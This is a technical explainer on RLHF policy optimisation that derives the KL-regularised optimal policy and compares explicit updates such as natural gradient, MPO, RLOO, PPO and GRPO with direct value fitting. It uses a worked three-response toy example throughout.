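# Policy optimisation for RLHF: explicit policy updates versus direct value fitting

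## What does RLHF optimise, and what are the two ways to do it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. They use RLHF for tasks such as summarising an article or answering an open question, where people can tell a good response from a bad one but can't write a formula for the difference.

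A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the language model is the policy, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to a response $y$ given a prompt $x$. Training usually starts from a model that has been trained to imitate good responses through supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

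### From comparisons to an objective

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set much of the pattern. Their labellers read four continuations of a text and picked the best, and the reward model learned to give the picked one the highest score. After training on 5,000 such choices, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Pairs are a simpler format than fours, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual statistical model for them, the Bradley–Terry model:

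$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 means people pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model is normally a language model too, but its output layer produces one number instead of next-token probabilities (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

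Training the policy for the highest expected score alone goes wrong. The reward model learned from text that the original model wrote, and its scores mean little far from such text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for leaving the reference model, and the objective has kept that form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

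The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. $\beta$ was hard to choose because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL at a target.

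The same algorithms also work with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3*, the slides of a course on RLHF, that developers often reduce or drop the penalty for these rewards, because the policy can exploit them less than it can a learned score. This affects how to interpret the evidence, because a run with $\beta = 0$ optimises a different objective, for which the closed-form optimum derived below does not exist.

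For example, suppose a prompt asks the way to the station and only three responses are possible: "Dunno", "Turn around" and "Turn left". The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so $J = 0.7$. A policy that always answers "Turn left" has an expected reward of 2, but its KL from the reference model is $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.609$, so $J \approx 0.391$. Always giving the highest-reward response is therefore worse on this objective than leaving the reference model unchanged.

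### One choice or many

We can describe how the policy writes a response in two ways. In the response view, the prompt is the situation, the entire response is a single action, and one reward follows. This is a contextual bandit. In the token view, each token is an action, and the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Each chosen token is added to the state, so the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token.

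The penalty comes to the same total in both views. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio of a response is a sum of log-ratios of tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Averaging both sides over responses sampled from $\pi$ turns the left side into the KL between whole responses and the right side into the expected sum of the token-level KLs along each response. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) state this identity in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, on the condition that the discount factor $\gamma$ equals 1. A smaller discount factor would shrink later terms of the sum and break the equality.

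The station example shows this if each word counts as one token. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 has a KL of 0.323 from the reference model, computed over whole responses. In the token-by-token calculation, the choice between "Dunno" and "Turn" contributes 0.223. The choice after "Turn" has a KL of 0.121, but it contributes only 0.100 because the policy reaches it 82.1% of the time. The sum is again 0.323. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would be 0.313.

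Unlike most reinforcement learning, RLHF almost never discounts. Lambert explains in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward scores the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give one token's contribution less weight than another's. He expects that discounting may become relevant again for agents that call tools and browse the web, where the steps are distinct decisions. The bandit and token-level views agree at $\gamma = 1$, so practitioners mix them freely. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls its environment a bandit but applies the KL penalty at every token.

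What the token view adds is a way to give different tokens of one response different amounts of credit.

### Value, action value and advantage

Credit of this sort needs an estimate of how well a half-written response is going. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ will collect on average from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average after the next token $a$ is already fixed. The advantage is the difference,

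$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better the token is than the policy's average at that point. Because choosing a token simply appends it, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals any immediate reward plus the value of the longer text.

Under the reference model, the station prompt has value 0.7. After "Turn" the value is $0.6\times1 + 0.4\times2 = 1.4$, so the advantage is $+0.7$ for "Turn" and $-0.7$ for "Dunno". For the next word, the advantage is $+0.6$ for "left" and $-0.4$ for "around". The advantages along "Turn left" add up to 1.3, which is its reward of 2 minus the prompt's value of 0.7. "Turn around" has a good first word and a poor second one, but a single score for the whole response ($1 - 0.7 = +0.3$) doesn't show the difference.

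The KL penalty is zero for the reference model, so these numbers are the same whether or not they include the penalty. Once the policy moves away from the reference model, including the penalty changes the numbers. A value that includes the penalty is called a soft value.

All these averages are taken over a particular policy's responses and change when that policy changes. In practice they are estimated from sampled responses, and the policy that generated them is called the sampler, $\mu$. Learning is on-policy when $\mu$ is the current policy and off-policy when $\mu$ is another model or an older copy. Lambert observes that the common policy-gradient algorithms are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in use, because waiting for fresh responses before every update slows training badly. The sampler and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, can both be earlier versions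 of the policy, but $\mu$ supplies the training data and developers refresh it often, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model the penalty is measured against and usually stays fixed.

### The optimal policy in closed form

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which is unusual in reinforcement learning and is the reason that there are two families of methods to compare. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is

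$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)},$$

where the last step only rewrites $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$. The numerator inside the logarithm looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

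Substituting $\pi^*$ back gives

$$J(\pi) = V^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad V^* = \beta\log Z$$

The term $V^*$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions match. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, and the best attainable score is $V^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derive this result the same way and credit it to earlier work. Brown and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to reach the same form for a single token, with the action value $Q$ in place of the reward.

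Taking logarithms turns the solution into an equation that holds for each response separately:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - V^*$$

In the station example $Z \approx 2.793$ and $V^* \approx 1.027$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $r - V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunno | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Turn around | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
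| Turn left | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

"Turn around" has a reward of 1, above the reference model's average of 0.7, but it still loses a little probability. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $V^*$, a log-average of exponentiated rewards that gives more weight to high rewards. How much more depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$ the optimal policy stays close to the reference model, at about (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts more than 99.99% of the probability on "Turn left".

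Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt raises $V^*$ by that constant and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. This is convenient because human comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses. The formula also multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

### Why nobody can just compute it

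$Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which gives about $10^{113}$ possible responses to each prompt. Reasoning models now generate answers of tens of thousands of tokens, so the sum has far more terms.

$Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model, so it can in principle be estimated by sampling. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal trade-off between reward and KL by sampling, in a controlled test with a small model and a known reward. But the average can depend heavily on responses that are almost never sampled. Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of one in a million, that response earns a reward of 2 while all others earn 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $\pi^*$ puts about 99.8% of its probability on that response,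 and a thousand samples from the reference model will miss it 99.9% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation even with a reward model.

Knowing $Z$ would still not be enough to compute $\pi^*$, because a language model writes one token at a time, and the optimal probability of the next token depends on the rewards of every possible continuation. Developers also can't set probabilities separately for each prompt, since one set of network weights has to serve every prompt. Every practical method therefore approximates $\pi^*$, and the methods differ in what they use to approximate it.

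### Move the policy, or fit the values

Since $J(\pi) = V^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, any change that raises $J$ brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$. One approach is therefore to sample responses, score them, and shift probability towards those that scored better than average, which doesn't require knowing $Z$. This is an explicit policy update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is popular for reasoning tasks, both work this way.

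The other approach, direct value fitting, starts from the equation $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r - V^*$. If a network supplied the right values, they would determine the optimal policy. A method can therefore use regression to train the values until equations of this kind hold on the observed responses, then take the policy that the values define.

Both kinds of method can use a value function, so having one does not distinguish them. PPO trains one alongside the policy, as a critic (hence "actor-critic"), and Lambert notes that it is the only policy-gradient algorithm in his comparison that needs to. The critic estimates advantages, but even a perfect critic would not change the policy until a separate update used those advantages, so actor-critic methods belong with the explicit updates. KLQ, the method of Brown and colleagues, has no policy loss. It builds the action value from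 the policy's log-probabilities plus a state value and fits the total by squared error, so correcting a value and changing the policy are the same step.

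## How do explicit policy updates work?

An explicit update moves probability towards responses that scored better than average. It can't move too much at once, because the scores came from the current policy's responses and the estimates become less reliable as the policy changes. Most methods therefore approximate the same ideal step, which raises the expected advantage subject to a penalty for moving away from the current policy.

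### The ideal step

Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy before the step. In each state $s$, the ideal step chooses the distribution over next tokens that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the old policy in place of the reference model and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. The closed-form solution therefore carries over:

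$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

This is the exponentially weighted update, which the optimisation literature calls policy mirror descent. It multiplies each token's old probability by the token's exponentiated advantage, then divides by $Z(s)$ so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Using the action value $Q$ instead of $A$ gives the same policy, because the two differ by $V(s)$, which is the same for every token and cancels in the division. In the response view, the reward takes the place of $Q$.

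The step size $\eta$ sets how far the policy moves. As it grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the step approaches policy iteration, the classical method of always switching to the action currently valued highest (*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2024). Policy iteration works when the values are exact, but it often oscillates when they are estimated (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, 2021). This oscillation is the main reason for penalising the distance from the old policy.

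The three responses in the station example have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the policy starts at the reference model and takes whole-response steps with $\eta = 0.5$ and no reference penalty. The last column gives each policy's score on the penalised objective with $\beta = 1$.

| Steps | Dunno | Turn around | Turn left | Expected reward | $J$ at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
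| 1 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 1.028 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 1.027 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.229 | 0.685 | 1.600 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.849 |

The second step gives exactly the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$, and the third goes past it. The exponents add up, so after $t$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t\eta r}$. This is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta = 1/(t\eta)$, so stopping after a chosen number of steps has the same effect as choosing $\beta$. If training continues, the policy converges on the highest-reward response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that after $t$ exact steps the shortfall in expected reward is at most $\log C/(\eta t)$. Here $C$ is the average over prompts of one divided by the starting model's probability of a best response. In the station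 example, $C$ is 5.

One token-level step with the reference model's token advantages and $\eta = 0.5$ gives slightly different probabilities, about (0.332, 0.318, 0.350). The response-level step raises "Turn" a little more because it uses the log of the average exponentiated reward over the continuations that can follow the word, while the token-level step uses the average reward. The difference vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks.

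### Adding the reference penalty

To stop the policy from overshooting, the step needs to include the penalty towards the reference model. The objective for one state then has two KL terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

In the response view, $f$ is the reward. In the token view, it is the action value including the KL penalties on later tokens but excluding the one on the current token, which already has its own term. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

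$$f - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every token. Collecting the $\log\pi$ terms, multiplying by $\eta$ and exponentiating gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \Big(\pi_{\text{old}}\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}\cdot e^{\eta f}\Big)^{1/(1+\eta\beta)}$$

The new policy is a geometric average of the old policy and the reference model, reweighted by $f$. When $\beta = 0$, this update reduces to the earlier one.

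Suppose a step leaves the policy unchanged, so $\pi_{\text{new}} = \pi_{\text{old}} = \pi$. The KL to the old policy is then zero, and the $1/\eta$ term drops out of the derivative condition, leaving $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{f/\beta}$. In the response view, this is $\pi^*$. In the token view, $f$ is the policy's own soft action value, and a policy that meets the condition in every state is again $\pi^*$. The step size therefore affects how quickly the policy reaches $\pi^*$, but not which policy it reaches.

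With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the station policy goes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.382, 0.320, 0.298), then to (0.307, 0.321, 0.373). After ten steps it is at (0.183, 0.294, 0.523), close to the optimum of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). It never overshoots, and each step multiplies the remaining gap in log-probability ratios by $1/(1+\eta\beta)$, which is two thirds here.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) writes the same step as $\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta\eta'}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\beta\eta'}\,e^{\eta' Q}$, which matches the formula above if $\eta' = \eta/(1+\eta\beta)$. In that notation the shrinking factor is $1-\eta'\beta$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that, for small enough steps, the KL from the optimum shrinks by at least this factor in a preference game, where a policy competes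 against a copy of itself. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their related algorithm for two-player games magnetic mirror descent. The "magnet" is the policy that the penalty pulls towards. In *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024), the magnet moves during training at its own learning rate.

Developers can also move the reference along with the policy instead of keeping it fixed. Huang and colleagues study this as a "reference reset", in which developers repeatedly set the reference to the latest policy and train against it for a while. Each round approximates one ideal step, and because the reference moves, a strong penalty no longer limits how far the policy can eventually go. This is useful for checkable rewards. The drawback with a learned reward model, shown in the table above, is that the policy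 moves past the optimum for any fixed $\beta$ and into text where the reward model may be wrong.

### Why a language model can't take the step exactly

In the response view, the obstacle is $Z$, which sums over every possible response. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that estimating $Z$ from a limited number of responses is unstable when the penalty is small, because a few exponentiated rewards dominate the average.

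In the token view, $Z(s)$ is easy to sum because it covers only the vocabulary. But the sum needs an advantage for every possible next token at every position, and training data contain only the tokens that the sampler chose. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that directly applying the step requires either a learned critic or compute-intensive sampling of extra responses from every partial response.

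Even perfect advantages would not be enough, because one set of weights serves every prompt. Keeping the formula itself as the policy would avoid changing the weights, but the exponents add up, so after $k$ steps the formula contains the advantages from all $k$ steps. Lazić and colleagues note that this would require storing every past advantage network and running all of them at each step, which is impractical for large models.

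So practical methods train the network to approximate the ideal step. Some, including BPO (Song and colleagues) and REBEL, do this by regression on log-probability ratios. The methods below use gradients of the expected reward or weighted supervised learning.

### Natural policy gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in the space of network weights $\theta$ that raises expected reward fastest. It follows from the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

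$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can estimate it without computing $Z$.

In the simplest policy, each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The gradient for a response's logit is $\pi(y)A(y)$. The ideal step would add $\eta A(y)$ to the logit, without the factor of $\pi(y)$ that makes the plain gradient small for rare responses.

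This factor can even make a good response less likely. Suppose the station policy has reached (0.1, 0.89, 0.01). "Turn left" has by far the largest advantage, 1.09 compared with 0.09 for "Turn around". But multiplying by the probabilities makes their logit changes proportional to 0.011 and 0.080, respectively. Softmax probabilities depend on relative logits, and the change for "Turn left" is below the probability-weighted average, so a small gradient step lowers the probability of the best response even though it raises the expected reward.

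Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model produces a best response at least one time in six. They prove that plain gradient ascent still makes such responses exponentially rare before it recovers, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a near-maximal reward. The construction is a worst case and measures success by unpenalised reward, so the result matters most for training that aims at near-perfect scores, which RLHF with a moderate $\beta$ does not.

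The natural policy gradient corrects for the extra factor:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,F^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta J, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta)^{\top}\big]$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the KL between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. So $F$ describes how much a change in the weights changes the policy's behaviour, and multiplying by $F^{\dagger}$ scales the step according to that change in behaviour.

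For the softmax policy with separate logits, $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}$. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of advantages gives $\pi(y)A(y)$, since the advantages average to zero under $\pi$. The inverse therefore turns the plain gradient $\pi(y)A(y)$ back into $A(y)$, so the natural gradient step is exactly the exponentially weighted update. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives this result for discounted rewards, and *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same form without discounting, which is the usual case in RLHF. For the penalised RLHF objective, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimisation error of a version of natural policy gradient falls exponentially with the number of steps, assuming linear rewards and policies whose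 logits are linear in fixed features.

In a language model the equality is only approximate. Tokens in different contexts share weights, so the natural gradient fits the advantages only as closely, in the least-squares sense, as those shared weights allow. With a billion weights, the matrix also has $10^{18}$ entries. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, avoids building it by using an iterative solver, and then searches along the resulting direction for an acceptable step.

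TRPO also replaces the KL penalty with a hard limit on the KL. Lazić and colleagues show that this change matters when advantages are noisy. They compared the two methods on a choice between two actions with noisy rewards, collecting 20 samples before each of 100 updates. With the penalty, the policy moves only a little when the estimated difference between the actions is small, so the noise averages out, and the policy converged on the better action in every setting they report. With the limit, the policy always moves as far as the limit allows, even when noise makes the worse action look better, and it kept oscillating.

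### Weighted maximum likelihood

Another approach calculates weights from the ideal step and trains the network on the weighted samples. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence from the ideal policy to the network, is the same as minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{e^{\eta A(y)}}{Z}\,\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight on each response. In the station example at $\eta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.65 for "Dunno", 1.07 for "Turn around" and 1.77 for "Turn left". All are positive, so the loss never directly lowers a response's probability. "Dunno" becomes less likely only because the loss raises the others more. For small $\eta$, the weight is close to $1+\eta A$. The 1 contributes nothing to the average gradient at the old policy, so the first update is about the same as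 an ordinary policy gradient step.

Three methods from robotics and control work this way:

- **Relative Entropy Policy Search (REPS)** sets a limit on the KL from the old behaviour and derives the temperature of the exponential weights from that limit.
- **Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO)** samples several actions in the same state, and a learned $Q$ function gives each one a score to exponentiate.
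- **Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR)** uses stored actions. It subtracts a learned state value from the reward that followed each action and exponentiates the difference, so it needs only one action per state.

Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, used a simplified version of MPO to train models of up to a billion parameters on data from 132 control tasks. They sampled ten actions in each state from a delayed copy of the policy. They also had to add an imitation loss on the stored actions, because the $Q$ function can overestimate actions far from the data. This loss was easy to combine with the policy loss because both are weighted log-likelihoods. Their evidence comes from robots and simulated bodies, so it doesn't show how well the method works for language.

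The network can also be fitted by minimising the KL in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$. This is equivalent to maximising the ideal step's penalised objective, and it leads back to policy gradients. The two directions would agree if the network could match the ideal policy exactly. When it can't, weighted maximum likelihood trains the network to cover everything the ideal policy would write, while the other direction trains it to avoid text that the ideal policy would rarely write. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) connects V-MPO, a variant of MPO with a state-value function, to the covering direction, and shows that PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping approximates both the natural gradient and mirror descent.

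### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE is the basic way to estimate the policy gradient by sampling. The policy writes responses, and each response's gradient gets a weight equal to its reward. The estimate is noisy, since which responses happen to come up varies a lot from batch to batch. Subtracting a baseline $b$ reduces the noise:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(R_i - b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

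A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)] = 0$. The difference $R_i - b_i$ estimates the advantage.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues advocated for RLHF in 2024, samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as each response's baseline:

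$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j, \qquad L_{\text{RLOO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Training treats $\hat A_i$ as a constant when it differentiates the loss. For four responses with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1, −1, 0.33 and 1.67. The average leaves out the response's own reward because including it would make the average depend on that response and would multiply every advantage by $(K-1)/K$.

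RLOO subtracts the reference penalty from the reward, so $R_i = r(y_i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$. Every token in the response then receives the same advantage.

### PPO: a clipped ratio and a critic

Generating responses is slow, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the responses no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio:

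$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces values outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. At the first gradient step, all ratios are 1 if $\mu$ is the current policy, and PPO makes an ordinary policy gradient update. At later steps, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ if its advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if its advantage is negative. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, for instance if a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still corrects it. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per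 batch are common.

If "Turn left" is treated as a single action, clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ stops its gradient once its probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.24, whereas the ideal step at $\eta = 0.5$ would raise it to 0.353. An action with an advantage of 0.01 would have the same limit on its probability ratio as one with an advantage of 1.3, although it would approach the limit more slowly. PPO therefore does not make an exponentially weighted update. The ratio can also leave the clipping range, because gradients from other tokens change the shared weights and the flat part of the loss has no gradient to pull the ratio back.

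Huang and colleagues separate the effects of clipping and the KL penalty by analysing simplified versions of PPO. They first remove the clip, penalise KL divergence from the latest policy, and take many gradient steps on each batch. For policies with fixed features and linear logits, this approximates the ideal step closely enough to avoid the exponential delay of plain REINFORCE. Adding clipping back limits the noise that large ratios add to the estimates, but it is the KL penalty that makes the optimisation easier. The analysis uses observed rewards and no critic, so it doesn't cover all of PPO.

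The critic is a second network, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts $V(s_t)$ at every token. In RLHF, each token's reward $r_t$ is its KL penalty, $-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The critic therefore learns a soft value, by regression on the rewards that followed each token. To judge a token, PPO compares the critic's predictions before and after it. The result is the temporal-difference error:

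$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ is the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the only later prediction the estimate uses is $V(s_{t+1})$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the later predictions cancel, leaving the total reward that actually followed minus $V(s_t)$.

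If we ignore the KL penalty, the response "Turn left" gives $\delta_1 = 1.4-0.7 = 0.7$ and $\delta_2 = 2-1.4 = 0.6$, because an exact critic for the reference model predicts 0.7 for the prompt and 1.4 after "Turn". For the word "Turn", $\lambda = 0$ gives an advantage of 0.7, $\lambda = 1$ gives 1.3, and $\lambda = 0.95$ gives 1.27. If the next word had been "around", $\lambda = 1$ would have given 0.3. Weighted by their probabilities, the two $\lambda = 1$ results average to the correct 0.7, but the estimate from a single response can be far from it. A low $\lambda$ reduces this noise but depends more on the critic being right. In long responses, even $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the error at the end a weight of only about 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier, so the final score affects early tokens mainly through the critic.

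### GRPO: a group in place of the critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio but removes the critic, which saves the memory for an additional model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\frac1G\sum_i\sum_t\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}}{|y_i|}$$

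Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$ is the divergence from the reference model at token $t$ of that response. The penalty is a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO and RLOO normally include it in the reward. All tokens of a response share one advantage, as in RLOO.

For the rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2, GRPO's advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would equal RLOO's advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Lambert shows this equivalence for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division.

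Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. With eight responses and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a correct response has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one and 1 if four are correct. Without the division, these would be 0.875 and 0.5. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. This can help when a rare correct answer is the most useful response in the batch, but it also makes the same $\beta$ a weaker restraint on prompts whose rewards vary little. If all the rewards are equal, the group gives no reward signal.

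### Which methods need what

| Method | Learned critic | Several samples per prompt or state | Explicitly exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | Optional | No | Yes, for softmax policies with separate logits |
| REPS | Yes, in multi-step problems | No | Yes |
| MPO | Yes, $Q$ | Yes, several actions per state | Yes |
| AWR | Yes, $V$ | No | Yes |
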